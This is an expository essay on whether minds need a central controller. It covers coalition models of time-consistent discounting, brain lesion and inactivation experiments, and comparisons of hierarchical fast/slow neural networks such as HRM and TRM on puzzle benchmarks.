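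However, nobody in the experiment waited for anything. The discount factors affected only the size of the payments, and in the main sessions people saw only the payments. People made much the same choices in additional sessions that displayed the tokens and discount factors. The results show that people who divide money among others tend to add up the benefits, with some concern for equality, and that this adding produces the present bias. The experiment could not test whether a brain adds up the values of its parts.

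### Weights anchored to a starting date

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that a coalition can be time-consistent without a dictator. They distinguish time consistency from stationarity and *time invariance*. Stationarity concerns only preferences held on the same date, while time invariance means that the agent ranks the streams ahead of it the same way on every date. A single exponential discounter has all three properties, and any two of them imply the third.

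On this analysis, Jackson and Yariv rule out stationarity. Their conditions also tacitly include time invariance, because the coalition's preferences are defined without a date. An agent whose preferences are not stationary will reverse its plans if it applies the same weights every day, but it could let the weights change. Zuber had made the assumption of time invariance visible by requiring preferences to be both time-consistent and independent of history, and by raising the question of whether we can ignore the past in the paper's subtitle.

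To see how the weights should change, let $w_i$ be the weight of part $i$ at the start. Viewed from the start, enjoyment that arrives $t$ steps after step $\tau$ has a weight of $w_i\,\delta_i^{\,\tau+t}$, which equals $(w_i\,\delta_i^{\,\tau})\,\delta_i^{\,t}$. When step $\tau$ comes, the coalition will rank the remaining options exactly as it did at the start if it multiplies each part's original weight by $\delta_i^{\,\tau}$. Scaled to add up to one, the new weights are

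$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i\,\delta_i^{\,\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\,\delta_j^{\,\tau}}.$$

Millner and Heal prove that, for a coalition that takes weighted sums, only weights of this form give time consistency.

In the example, the patient part's share of the weight rises from 50% at the start to 64% after one step, 76% after two, 95% after five and 99.7% after ten. When the 10 becomes available at step ten, the coalition values waiting for the 13 at 11.7, so it keeps to its plan. But by then the patient part is nearly a dictator. If the coalition is unexpectedly offered a choice at step ten between 10 now and 11.5 a step later, it waits, although the delayed reward is worth only 5.75 to the impatient part and would be worth 8.05 under equal weights.

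Millner and Heal defend this drift with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty. A planner divides it equally. Ada, who is impatient, spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves. If the planner divided what was left equally again after ten years, she would take Bertha's savings to pay for more of Ada's spending. Millner and Heal expect most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already had her enjoyment. Letting the weights drift avoids this, because it is equivalent to keeping fixed weights on what each twin enjoys over the whole period since the inheritance.

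The twins also show that the coalition doesn't need anyone to recalculate its weights. Suppose each part starts with 100 units and earns no interest, and its enjoyment at each step grows with the logarithm of what it spends. The best plan for each is to spend a fraction $1-\delta$ of what it has left at each step. After ten steps the impatient part has 0.1 units and the patient part has 34.9, which is 99.7% of the combined remainder. The balances reproduce the anchored weights exactly, and neither part has ruled the other. This method requires a good that can be divided, as a person can divide her free evenings between painting and music. It has no obvious counterpart for one cake that the whole person either eats or leaves.

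Drifting weights are less plausible when the membership changes. In Millner and Heal's example, a country finds oil, and the citizens alive in each generation decide how much to extract. Each generation has its own opinions and little reason to honour weights set by an earlier one, so reversals are likely. Millner and Heal present this as a description of how such groups behave, not as a recommendation.

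A mind could be like the twins, if its parts are lasting systems such as regions of the striatum with different horizons, or more like the generations, if its parts are momentary selves such as the one-period doers in Thaler and Shefrin's model. It is also unclear when a mind's weights would have started to drift. If the drift had started in early childhood, the impatient part would have almost no influence on an adult unless the parts' discount factors were extremely close. Adults who plan to skip the cake and then buy it are evidence against such an early start.

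There is some evidence that households work like the twins. In a study that Millner and Heal discuss, Adams and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that couples choose with one shared discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for a model whose weights drift as described above. Adams and colleagues took this as a sign that differences in patience make households inconsistent, but under Millner and Heal's definitions it is evidence of consistency. Millner and Heal also object that Jackson and Yariv's laboratory test measured only stationarity, because each person chose once between fixed streams. To test time consistency, an experimenter would let someone choose a plan, deliver its first step, and then ask whether they wanted to continue.

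### A committee with vetoes

The theorem also doesn't apply to a coalition that leaves some pairs of options unranked. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* imagines a committee that changes what it has only if every member agrees. The pizza eater who never swaps toppings behaves like such a committee.

Nobody can lead the committee through a series of trades to a sure loss, because every change it accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before. A series of trades that returned the committee to its starting point minus a fee would leave its members worse off, so one of them would have vetoed a trade along the way.

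A unanimous committee still has no single utility function, meaning a score for each option such that the committee always moves to a higher score. Suppose the members all prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how anchovy compares with either. If disagreement counts as a tie, anchovy must have the same score as both pepperoni and mushroom, even though pepperoni must score higher than mushroom. Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match those of some unanimous committee. Behaviour alone therefore can't show that an agent has separate members inside it, even if its choices fit a committee.

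Wentworth's examples were pizzas and financial markets, but the rule would also apply to the choice between 10 and 13. If the plan is to take the 10, the impatient part vetoes any change, and if the plan is to wait for the 13, the patient part does. Neither part's preference depends on how near the rewards are, so the same part vetoes a change whether the 10 is ten steps away or within reach. The coalition therefore never reverses an agreed plan, even though neither part is a dictator.

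This holds for longer plans too. If all the parts would agree at some later date to switch to a different continuation, they would all have preferred a plan with that switch from the start, because each part is time-consistent. So if nobody can improve a plan with everyone's consent today, nobody will be able to later, unless something new turns up. Another paper by Heal and Millner, *Discounting Under Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion about a planner who balances people with different discount rates and cannot commit to a plan. The planner's plans are not time-consistent, but they are renegotiation-proof, so they are stable when someone proposes a change.

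A drawback of this rule is that the outcome depends on the coalition's starting plan. Two agents with identical parts and the same options could differ for life because one began with a plan to take the 10 and the other with a plan to wait. If there is no standing plan, something other than the rule has to supply one, perhaps a habit, a coin toss or an average of the parts' values taken well in advance. A part that could choose the standing plans would have most of the power in the coalition. The rule also fails if one part can act alone, as when the impatient part already controls the hand and can eat the cake despite a veto.

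### Contracts that turn a committee into one agent

Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with a co-author four years later, credits a critic with convincing him that a committee with vetoes wastes opportunities. In the new example, two people score three pizzas as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

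John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom and can only get to pepperoni through anchovy, John vetoes the swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes the swap to pepperoni. They would do better to sign a contract in advance in which John agrees not to veto the swap from mushroom to anchovy and David agrees not to veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each time both swaps happen, each of them gains 2 from one swap and loses 1 from the other, for a net gain of 1.

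If opportunities for one swap are more common than for the other, a fixed contract could harm one of the members. They can then let chance decide which vetoes to drop, with probabilities that keep the expected number of anchovy pizzas unchanged. The net effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Wentworth and his co-author conclude that committees have a reason to keep signing such contracts until they behave like an agent with one utility function.

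Similar contracts would help the patient and impatient parts. Suppose they choose between 10 and 13 three times: now, in five steps and in six steps. The standing plan is to wait for the 13 the first time and take the 10 the other two times. A contract that reverses all three decisions is worth about 3.3 to the impatient part, which gets 10 units at once and hardly values what happens later. The patient part loses 1.7 on the first decision but gains 1.9 on the later two. Both should sign, although one or the other would have vetoed each change on its own.

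In five steps the impatient part will regret signing, because it will then value the 10 at 10 and the delayed 13 at 6.5. The contract holds only if the patient part's veto still works or something else enforces the deal, and enforcement inside one person can be fragile, as Ainslie's account of precedent showed. Like anchored weights, the contract gives the impatient part its way early and the patient part its way later. A coalition that signed every worthwhile contract on its first day would probably end up close to Millner and Heal's solution, with that day as the starting date.

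*Why Not Subagents?* presents its argument as a sketch and lists several gaps. The parts may disagree about which offers are likely to come, so that no set of probabilities appeals to both. They have to look ahead when they sign the contract but follow simple preferences when they trade. If an option is useful mainly because the committee can exchange it later, its value changes as time runs out, and the contract has to allow for that. These requirements are demanding for parts of a mind, and much more so for habits than for the large subagents Ngo describes.

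### Where a mind may not fit the assumptions

In the theorem, every part has a fixed discount factor, but people's patience can vary with their circumstances. This weakens both the case for a ruling part and the case against one. A single ruler guarantees time consistency only if its preferences don't change. Suppose the patient part rules alone and, with a discount factor of 0.9, plans to wait for the 13. If fatigue has lowered its factor to 0.7 by the time the 10 arrives, waiting is worth only 9.1, so it takes the 10 and reverses its own plan.

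Jackson and Yariv argue that shared outcomes are a natural assumption for several motives in one person, because the motives share the same consumption. This is true of eating a cake, which affects every part of the person, but less clearly true of attention or free time, which the parts could divide among themselves. The theorem also requires each part to rank whole streams of outcomes. A reflex does not rank streams, and a dopamine neuron with a discount factor may only be predicting rewards for some other process to use. If a mind's parts are predictors, they may have no conflicting preferences to combine.

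Unanimity is harder to give up in principle, since it seems perverse for an agent to refuse what all its parts want. In practice, giving it up might do little harm. The coalition with a factor of 0.7 overruled its parts only over a loan-like sequence of gain, loss and gain, and each part missed a benefit of 3 units in a deal that moved 288. An agent that seldom met such sequences could adopt a compromise factor, keep all its plans, and rarely violate unanimity in a way that mattered.

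Jackson and Yariv describe the evidence on how often people reverse their plans as mixed: many people look time-consistent in simple laboratory choices, but models with present bias explain a good deal about saving and exercise. They also warn that pooling the choices of people who discount exponentially, but with different discount factors, can produce present bias that none of them has. Evidence of conflicting parts within one mind therefore has to come from one person's choices over time.

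### Whether time consistency is a fair test of coherence

The usual objection to reversals is that other people can profit from them. Suppose the coalition with equal weights holds a claim to 10 units due in ten steps. It would pay 0.2 units today to exchange this for a claim to 13 units due in eleven steps, because the exchange raises the average value from 1.75 to 2.04. Ten steps later, it would pay another 0.5 units to change back. It would then have its original 10 units, less 0.7 in fees.

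The coalition loses money this way, though, only if it fails to predict its own later choices. If it can see today that it will change back, the first exchange is worth nothing to it, and it will not pay for one. It might instead pay for a way to bind itself, such as a contract that makes the later claim final. So a coalition can be time-inconsistent and still avoid this sure loss, and locking up savings or putting an alarm clock across the room may be signs that an agent is competently managing preferences that will shift.

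An agent can also choose consistently and very poorly. If its impatient part rules alone, it takes the 10 every time and never reverses. By the standard of time consistency, it does better than a coalition that gives both parts an equal say at every date and sometimes changes course. Whether changing course is a fault depends on how much the enjoyment each part has already had should count against it now, which the test doesn't measure. For Ada and Bertha, it seems to count a great deal. Many people would hesitate to say that the resolutions a person made at twenty should still bind her at forty, when she would overrule them.

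## What happens when a supposed controller is removed or disturbed

Mathematics can show that a coalition could work without a controller, but not whether a particular brain does. Recordings rarely settle the question either. Kokotovic's systems A and B, for example, have identical time constants and differ only in which part receives the command. Holding the fast part still would distinguish them. The slow part would stop responding to the command in A, where the command goes to the fast part, but would carry on as before in B.

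A signal can also appear in brain regions that don't use it. In *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain*, Imani, Radkani and colleagues (2023) found neurons across the brain whose firing climbs as evidence for a choice builds up. Some of these neurons may be adding up the evidence, while others may only receive a copy of the total. *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* separates three questions: whether a decision needs a region, how the region represents the evidence, and when it contributes. Silencing a region with a drug helps test whether the decision needs it, and recordings help show how it represents the evidence. Timing matters because a decision may need a region only after the evidence has been added up, for example to carry out the choice.

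Removing a part can show that it is necessary, but not that it is in control. A house goes cold if someone removes either the thermostat or the boiler. Making a small change to each would distinguish them. Turning the thermostat up by two degrees brings the room to a new temperature, whereas fitting a slightly weaker boiler doesn't change the temperature, because the boiler runs for longer. Damaging a brain area is more like removing the thermostat than turning it up, so it has the same limitation.

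A removal that does no harm is also ambiguous, because the rest of the brain may have compensated, some of the part may have survived, or the task may never have needed it. Removal can also cause harm beyond the loss of the part's own function, because losing one area disturbs the areas connected to it.

### Rats without medial prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex is the usual candidate for a controller. According to an influential theory, it maintains activity representing the current goal and sends signals that favour the pathways suited to that goal. Park and colleagues set out to test this theory in rats. They call the strong version the central-computation hypothesis, which says that the medial prefrontal cortex is essential for the computations behind cognitive control. On the rival local-computation hypothesis, other circuits can perform these computations for the kind of information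 they already handle.

The rats walked on a round platform that turned once a minute. One sixth of the circle gave a mild shock, and this zone stayed fixed in the room while the floor moved through it. A rat that sat still would be carried into the zone about ten times in a ten-minute trial. To avoid it, the rat had to navigate by landmarks in the room and ignore smells and marks on the floor, which were just as noticeable but misleading.

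Before training, Park and colleagues injected a toxin that destroyed tissue in the medial prefrontal cortex of ten rats. Eight control rats had the same surgery with a harmless injection. The two groups learned to avoid the zone equally well over sixteen trials and remembered it equally well a day later.

The groups differed only after the team moved the shock to the opposite side. Both groups learned the new location on the first day. All eight control rats entered the new zone less often at the start of the second day than at the start of the first, but only six of the ten rats with lesions did. The evidence for this deficit is modest, because it comes from the first five minutes of each day, and the groups did not differ over the two days as a whole. Park and colleagues conclude that the medial prefrontal cortex helps a rat choose between an old memory and a new one. Forgetfulness is a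 less likely explanation, since the same rats had remembered the original zone overnight.

The team also recorded from the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, in three rats from each group. In a normal rat on this platform, hippocampal activity switches every few seconds between representing the rat's position in the room and its position on the floor. It represents position in the room more often when the rat is near the shock zone, and position on the floor more often when the rat is far from it. The lesioned rats still showed this pattern while avoiding the original zone, although six rats are too few to rule out a modest change.

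The lesion did affect other brain regions. Among fourteen of them, the number of pairs whose metabolic activity rose and fell together from rat to rat dropped from fifteen to seven. Before the rats had learned about the shock, the lesion also halved a measure of how much the firing of hippocampal neurons varied between visits to the same place. So the prefrontal cortex influences the hippocampus, perhaps through other areas. The experiment did not test whether the hippocampus influences the prefrontal cortex.

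Compensation by other circuits is a serious worry, since nearly two weeks passed between surgery and training. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which temporarily silencing the area with a drug also left avoidance intact, and a drug gives the brain much less time to reorganise. They add that even if other circuits took over, the medial prefrontal cortex could not have been essential. That is right, but it refutes only the strong hypothesis. The area may still have been in control before it was removed, just as a firm's director may have been in charge even if her deputy runs things equally well after she leaves.

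Critics could also say that the task never needed cognitive control. Park and colleagues reply that this objection would be circular if its only basis were that rats can do the task without a prefrontal cortex. They also have independent evidence that the task requires control. In earlier studies, rodents with disrupted hippocampal function avoided the shock normally when shallow water hid the floor's misleading cues, so the task had been hard because it required ignoring those cues.

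The rats with lesions still acted coherently. They walked as far as the others and steered away from the shock while the floor carried them towards it. But they had difficulty when the goal had to change, so there may still be a more modest hierarchy in which the prefrontal cortex matters for changing goals but much less for pursuing them.

### Cooling the parietal cortex in monkeys

Other parts can also influence the supposed controller. *Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* describes recordings in two macaques from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps direct gaze and attention. The researchers temporarily inactivated the parietal cortex, which comes earlier in the visual hierarchy, by cooling it with implanted loops.

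With the parietal cortex working normally, the frontal neurons fell into two groups, with average time constants of about 27 and 103 milliseconds and few neurons in between. Shi and colleagues had found no such gap in their mouse recordings. One area may therefore contain separate clusters of fast and slow neurons even if time constants vary continuously across the brain as a whole.

Cooling the parietal cortex raised the average time constant of frontal eye field neurons from 70 to 84 milliseconds. The time constants of the fast neurons rose by 30 milliseconds on average, and those of the slow ones by only 2. The frontal eye field became slower without its parietal input, which counts against the idea that this input is what makes it slow. The study's explanation is that parietal signals are relatively fast, and that losing them exposes the slower rhythms of the frontal circuits.

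The parietal input did little to set the slow neurons' speed but contributed a great deal to what they represented. The monkeys saw displays in which one item stood out from identical distractors. From 200 milliseconds after a display appeared, the slow neurons carried more information than the fast ones about where the odd item was. Cooling the parietal cortex cut a measure of this information by 56% in the slow neurons and 20% in the fast ones.

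The experiment tested only the influence of parietal on frontal cortex, though fibres run both ways between them, and the effect may also have travelled through other areas. The result does not show that the parietal cortex governs the frontal eye field, because the location of a conspicuous object is information, like the fully open valve in a chemical plant, rather than a target. In earlier work with the same animals, cooling made eye movements less sensitive to conspicuous objects. The monkeys went on looking around, so their actions were still coherent, but different things attracted their gaze.

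Researchers could test the other direction by cooling the frontal eye field and recording from the parietal cortex. The study also predicts that neurons in the frontal eye field should become faster if a slower frontal area that feeds into it is silenced. If both predictions held, each area's time constant would depend partly on its neighbours, as expected under the distributed view.

### Disturbing three parts of one circuit

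Sometimes disturbing any one of several brain areas impairs performance on a task. In *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit* (Marche, Trudel and colleagues, 2026), macaques chose between a left and a right option that gave juice with different probabilities. In one version of the task, the probabilities were linked, so that when one option was good the other was usually bad, and from time to time they swapped. In the other version, the probabilities changed independently.

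The monkeys seemed to learn about the link. After two unrewarded choices in a row, they switched 73% of the time in the linked version and 53% in the independent one. Marche and colleagues modelled this behaviour using an estimate of how likely the good and bad options were to have swapped. Brain scans of four monkeys showed activity related to this estimate in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, near the top of the frontal lobe, and in the hippocampus. Activity in a region of the thalamus varied with how much better one option was than the other.

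The team then aimed 40 seconds of ultrasound, which can alter behaviour for about an hour, at one of these regions at a time in three other monkeys. Ultrasound at each target reduced the effect of the swap estimate on the monkeys' choices and lowered the rate at which they earned juice, but how the choices changed depended on the target.

| Region disturbed | What happened to switching |
|---|---|
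| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | It depended only on how well the current option had been paying |
| Hippocampus | The swap estimate no longer guided it |
| Thalamus | A higher swap estimate made it less likely |

The prefrontal cortex could be the controller here, since disturbing it removed the influence of almost everything except recent reward. It could equally be where information from the other regions comes together, in which case disturbing it would have a wide effect even if it did not control those regions. The study used three monkeys, so the differences between regions also call for caution. The overall patterns after hippocampal and thalamic disturbance did not differ reliably, although the effect of the swap estimate differed significantly between the two.

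These results do not show which brain regions influence which others. In the scans, activity in the prefrontal cortex was coupled with activity in the hippocampus and thalamus, but this is a correlation. The ultrasound experiment measured changes in choices, not how disturbing one region altered activity in the others. Anatomically, signals can travel in both directions between the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, so a loop is at least possible.

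After the prefrontal disturbance, the monkeys followed a simpler rule of staying with an option while it rewarded them well and leaving when it stopped. Similarly, when the planner in Brooks's robot fails, the lower layers keep the robot moving safely. The monkeys kept coherence in action because their choices still formed a sensible strategy, but they got less reward because they no longer used what they had learned about the link. The task could not show whether they would accept a series of trades leading to a sure loss, which is a different failure from getting less reward.

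### Silencing areas while mice weigh evidence

Removing a brain area for weeks or disturbing it for an hour can't show when during a decision it matters. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, Pinto, Tank and Brody (2022) used light to silence areas of mouse cortex for part of a single decision. For about four seconds, each mouse ran along a virtual corridor while towers flashed up on both sides. After two more seconds without towers, it had to turn towards the side where more had appeared. Pinto and colleagues silenced seven areas, alone or in groups, during one of six stretches of the corridor.

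To find out which evidence a mouse had used, they divided the towers by when they appeared and fitted a formula to the choices:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_k w_k E_k.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of turning right, $b$ is the mouse's bias towards one side, $E_k$ is the number of right-hand towers minus left-hand towers in period $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that period. On average, undisturbed mice gave early and late towers about the same weight.

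The pattern of a mouse's errors shows which evidence it lost when an area was silenced. Suppose a mouse with no bias sees three more towers on the right than on the left in the first period, then one more on the left in each of the next two. If every weight is 0.4, the weighted sum is 0.4 and the mouse turns right 60% of the time. If silencing reduces the first period's weight to zero, the sum is −0.8 and the chance of a right turn drops to 31%. If it reduces only the last period's weight to zero, the chance rises to 69%.

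Silencing any of the seven areas impaired the mice. Silencing the posterior parietal cortex reduced their use of towers that appeared while the light was on or up to half a second earlier. Silencing each of the three frontal areas sharply reduced their use of towers from 1 to 1.5 seconds earlier. Silencing the frontal areas together reduced the use of this older evidence significantly more than silencing four posterior areas together.

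The division was not neat, because silencing the primary visual cortex also affected the use of evidence from 1 to 1.5 seconds earlier, though not from half a second to a second earlier. The light affected tissue at least 2 mm across, which can include neighbouring areas, and silencing one area may have changed activity in others. Recordings from the cortex of other mice doing the same task did show longer time constants in frontal areas, in line with the gradient in resting animals, but the order of areas by time constant did not exactly match the silencing results.

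These findings are good evidence that parts with different time constants divide the labour, but parts can do that without a controller. In a toy model, the turn depends on the sum of two running totals of the same towers, one with a time constant of half a second and the other with one of five seconds. The slow total supplies 61% of the remaining weight for a tower seen a quarter of a second ago, and 90% for one seen 1.25 seconds ago. Silencing the slow total would therefore weaken the influence of old evidence most, even though neither total sends a signal to the other. The model doesn't reproduce the even weighting of undisturbed mice, so it can't be the whole mechanism, but it shows that this pattern of losses can occur without the slow part controlling the fast one.

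Pinto and colleagues leave open whether the areas add up evidence in parallel or pass it along a chain from fast areas to slow ones. In a chain, the frontal areas would get their evidence from the faster areas, and holding it for longer would not mean that they set the faster areas' targets. If the frontal cortex did set the targets, changing its activity should change what the mouse was trying to do, for example by making it head for the side with fewer towers, whereas a mouse that ignores old towers is still trying to find the side with more.

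Silencing two of the frontal areas also made the mice rely less on towers that appeared after the light had gone off, which suggests that these areas do more than store memories. The mice may have committed to a turn too early, which would mean that these areas help determine when a decision ends. Alternatively, the silencing may have had lingering effects.

It is also unclear where the brain combines the evidence, though candidates include the striatum, the cerebellum and the medial prefrontal cortex. The effect of silencing several areas at once did not match an even average of their separate effects, so the brain may give some areas more weight than others. Whether the area that combines the evidence is in charge depends on what sets those weights, as with the selector in the basal ganglia.

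The mice kept running and choosing, so coherence in action remained. Their decisions depended on a shorter period of the past, and a mouse might turn left after evidence that would normally have made it turn right. The experiment did not test time consistency.

### People whose hemispheres have been disconnected

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere sees the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, and the left hemisphere usually produces speech. *Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers on both sides of the debate, describes a patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on his left, his left hand drew a cowboy hat, but he could not explain why.

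Split-brain surgery cuts the corpus callosum, which links the two hemispheres, but it doesn't remove a controller. Patients keep the structures below the cortex that connect with both hemispheres, so the surgery would leave any controller there in place. Studying these patients can therefore show how much coordination depends on the corpus callosum, but not that people lack a central controller.

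Outside the laboratory, coordination survives surprisingly well. Patients behave in socially ordinary ways and report feeling unchanged, although researchers have not systematically observed their everyday behaviour in much detail. Coherence in action does sometimes fail, as it does with the heater and the air conditioner. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes cases in which a patient knows what to wear but one hand reaches for something else.

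Yair Pinto and colleagues (not the Pinto of the mouse experiments) challenged the textbook account in *Split brain* (2017). They found that two patients could not compare images on opposite sides of the visual field, but could report the presence and location of a stimulus anywhere in the field, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech. The patients also identified objects well above chance. In its account of the study, Oxford University Press (2017) describes one agent that controls the whole body while the two streams of vision remain separate.

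In *Unifying control over the body* (2018), Volz, Hillyard and colleagues argue that two hemispheres could produce the same behaviour by exchanging cues through the body. For example, a tiny movement of the eyes or face could indicate to one hemisphere where the other had seen something. They cite a patient, LB, who could name numbers from 2 to 9 that only his right hemisphere had seen. He took longer for larger numbers, and explained that he counted silently until one "stood out". The speaking hemisphere could count through the numbers while the other signalled when to stop.

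Volz and colleagues offer two further explanations. Crude information about location may cross below the cortex, and each hemisphere may have some control over the hand on its own side. A patient called JW saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Both hemispheres had controlled the same hand, but neither had combined the two words.

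Yair Pinto and colleagues answered that the patient pointed to a location about as quickly whether or not the signal had to cross between hemispheres, which leaves little time for cueing. Volz and colleagues replied that patients have had years to practise, and that the original study gave no reaction times for spoken answers, where a delay would be most revealing. In their review, de Haan and colleagues considered the three explanations compatible and concluded that perception is largely split while control of action stays unified under certain conditions.

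Weaker coordination can even improve performance. Volz and colleagues cite an experiment in which split-brain patients found a target about twice as fast when the display covered both halves of the visual field instead of one, as though each hemisphere were searching its own side. People with an intact corpus callosum were no faster with the wider display.

A later study, *Visual integration across fixation*, suggests that the speed of integration matters. It describes a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching two images across the midline but felt confident in his answers. When the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine information from the two sides. The study proposes that the corpus callosum normally supports fast, automatic integration, and that a slower, deliberate route can work without it. These patients may therefore coordinate much better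 over seconds than within a fraction of a second.

The two hemispheres' actions mostly fit together, apart from episodes of conflict between the hands, but whether the hemispheres house one conscious subject or two is a separate question. The visual tests did not measure the other two kinds of coherence, because the patients did not have to stick to plans or make trades. An experimenter could test trading by flashing one hemisphere an offer to swap an apple for a pear and flashing the other the reverse offer, with a small fee for each swap. If the hemispheres had opposite tastes and either could accept by pointing, the patient might pay to swap back and forth. A committee with the same opposing tastes would refuse both offers if each member had a veto. If cues or pathways below the cortex let each hemisphere learn what the other had just done, the patient should stop swapping after a few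 rounds.

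## Whether artificial agents gain from separate fast and slow modules

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training. An engineer can give every unit the same time constant and see whether the network still behaves sensibly, which a neuroscientist can't do with the neurons in a monkey's brain. The engineer can also merge two parts of the network, or remove one, and retrain the result from scratch. Artificial systems therefore allow a cleaner test of whether fast and slow parts help, though only on the tasks that engineers choose.

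### A robot with fast and slow units

*Emergence of Functional Hierarchy in a Multiple Timescale Neural Network Model* (Yamashita and Tani, 2008) describes a small humanoid robot whose network had sixty fast internal units and twenty slow ones. All the units updated at every 150-millisecond step, but the fast units had a time constant of 5 steps (0.75 seconds) and the slow units one of 70 steps (10.5 seconds). Of the two groups, only the fast units exchanged signals directly with the units for the arm joints and the camera.

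Yamashita and Tani guided the robot's hands through five routines, such as clapping or lifting a block up and down three times, and trained the network to reproduce them. They gave the slow units a different starting state for each routine and started the rest of the network in the same state every time. Over five training runs, the robot succeeded in 99% of tests, with the block in any of five positions.

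The fast units repeated the same pattern of activity each time the robot lifted the block, and the pattern shifted when the block was in a different place. Activity in the slow units changed gradually over the whole routine and hardly depended on where the block was. This suggested that the fast units had come to represent reusable movements and the slow units their order. To test this, Yamashita and Tani froze every connection except those of the slow units and trained the network on two new sequences, one of which was to lift the block three times and then move it from side to side. The robot performed both perfectly, and the fast units' patterns for each movement were much the same as before.

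They also retrained the network with the slow units sped up. When all the units had a time constant of 5 steps, the learning error was significantly higher, and the increase was larger for the new sequences than for the original routines. The network performed best when the slow time constant was more than five times the fast one.

Giving all the units the same time constant also removed the network's only slow units. The experiment therefore shows that the robot needed some slow units, but not that they had to form a separate group. A network with time constants spread evenly between 5 and 70 steps might have done as well. Yamashita and Tani acknowledge that the restricted wiring and their choice of starting states may have helped the division of labour form, although neither was enough when the time constants were equal. *A Neurodynamic Account of Spontaneous Behaviour*, about a related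 robot network with more levels, also reports that stable action depended on the timescales.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, applied the idea to puzzles. Their model, known as HRM, has a fast module and a slow one, each a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Let $x$ be the puzzle, $z_L$ the state of the fast module and $z_H$ the state of the slow one. At every step $i$, the fast module revises its state:

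$$z_L^{i} = f_L(z_L^{i-1},\, z_H^{i-1},\, x).$$

The slow state stays fixed for $T$ steps, and then changes once:

$$z_H^{i} = f_H(z_H^{i-1},\, z_L^{i}).$$

The modules update at different rates. After a few cycles, the program reads an answer from the slow state. It can then stop or run the whole procedure again from where it left off, up to sixteen times. In training, the program compares its answer with the correct one after each run and adjusts the network.

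Wang and colleagues designed HRM to address the tendency of recurrent networks to settle early, after which further steps change little. In HRM, the fast module moves towards a resting state that depends on $z_H$, so each change in $z_H$ sends it towards a different one. This is close to Tikhonov's theorem, where the fast variables settle while the slow ones stand still. But Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out in *Less is More* that the experiments used only two fast steps for each slow one, so the fast module probably never settled.

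HRM has 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny for a transformer, and it trained on about a thousand examples per task. It solved 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes. The language models in the comparison solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, HRM scored 40.3% and OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size scored 21%, but it lacked HRM's repeated runs as well as its hierarchy.

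Wang and colleagues also claimed a likeness to the brain. They measured how many independent directions a module's state varied in, using the participation ratio

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If the variance is spread evenly over ninety directions, the ratio is 90, and if nearly all of it lies along one, the ratio is close to 1. In mouse cortex, the ratio rises from sensory areas to association areas by a factor of about 2.25. In the trained HRM, it was 30 for the fast module and 90 for the slow one. Before training, it was about 41 for both.

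The researchers call this evidence correlational. The participation ratio also measures how much a module's states vary, not how quickly they change. The program reads its answer from the slow module's state, so that state has to differ from one Sudoku to the next. Since the measurement covered a hundred Sudokus, the slow module's high score might reflect little more than a hundred different answers.

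### What happened when others took the model apart

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI, tested HRM on a hundred hidden puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, which is lower than HRM's score on the public puzzles but too high for the model merely to have been fitted to those puzzles.

The foundation's researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, keeping the repeated runs and the training data. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. HRM does more computing per run, which may explain part of the gap. Repetition mattered far more than the two modules did. A second run raised the score by 13 points, and going from one run to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came during training. A model trained with many runs did over 15 points better even when it was limited to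 a single run for its answer.

In the same analysis, scores fell when the researchers raised or lowered the number of fast and slow steps. This seems to favour the hierarchy, but the scores may have fallen because the rest of the program suited the original numbers.

Jolicoeur-Martineau went further and built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), whose paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. TRM is one small two-layer network that keeps a current answer, $y$, and a set of working notes, $z$. It revises the notes six times, using the puzzle and the current answer, then uses the notes to revise the answer once. It goes through this whole cycle three times per run. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared several versions on the hard Sudokus.

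| Version | Networks | States | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 55.0 |
| TRM | 1 | 2 | 87.4 |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4 |
| TRM with notes split up | 1 | 7 | 77.6 |
| TRM without a separate answer | 1 | 1 | 71.9 |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 1 | 2 | 56.5 |

Giving TRM separate networks for the fast and slow jobs doubled its size and made it perform worse. Most of TRM's lead over HRM seems to come from how it is trained. HRM saves memory during training by tracing errors back through only the last two steps, and TRM did hardly better than HRM when it used the same shortcut.

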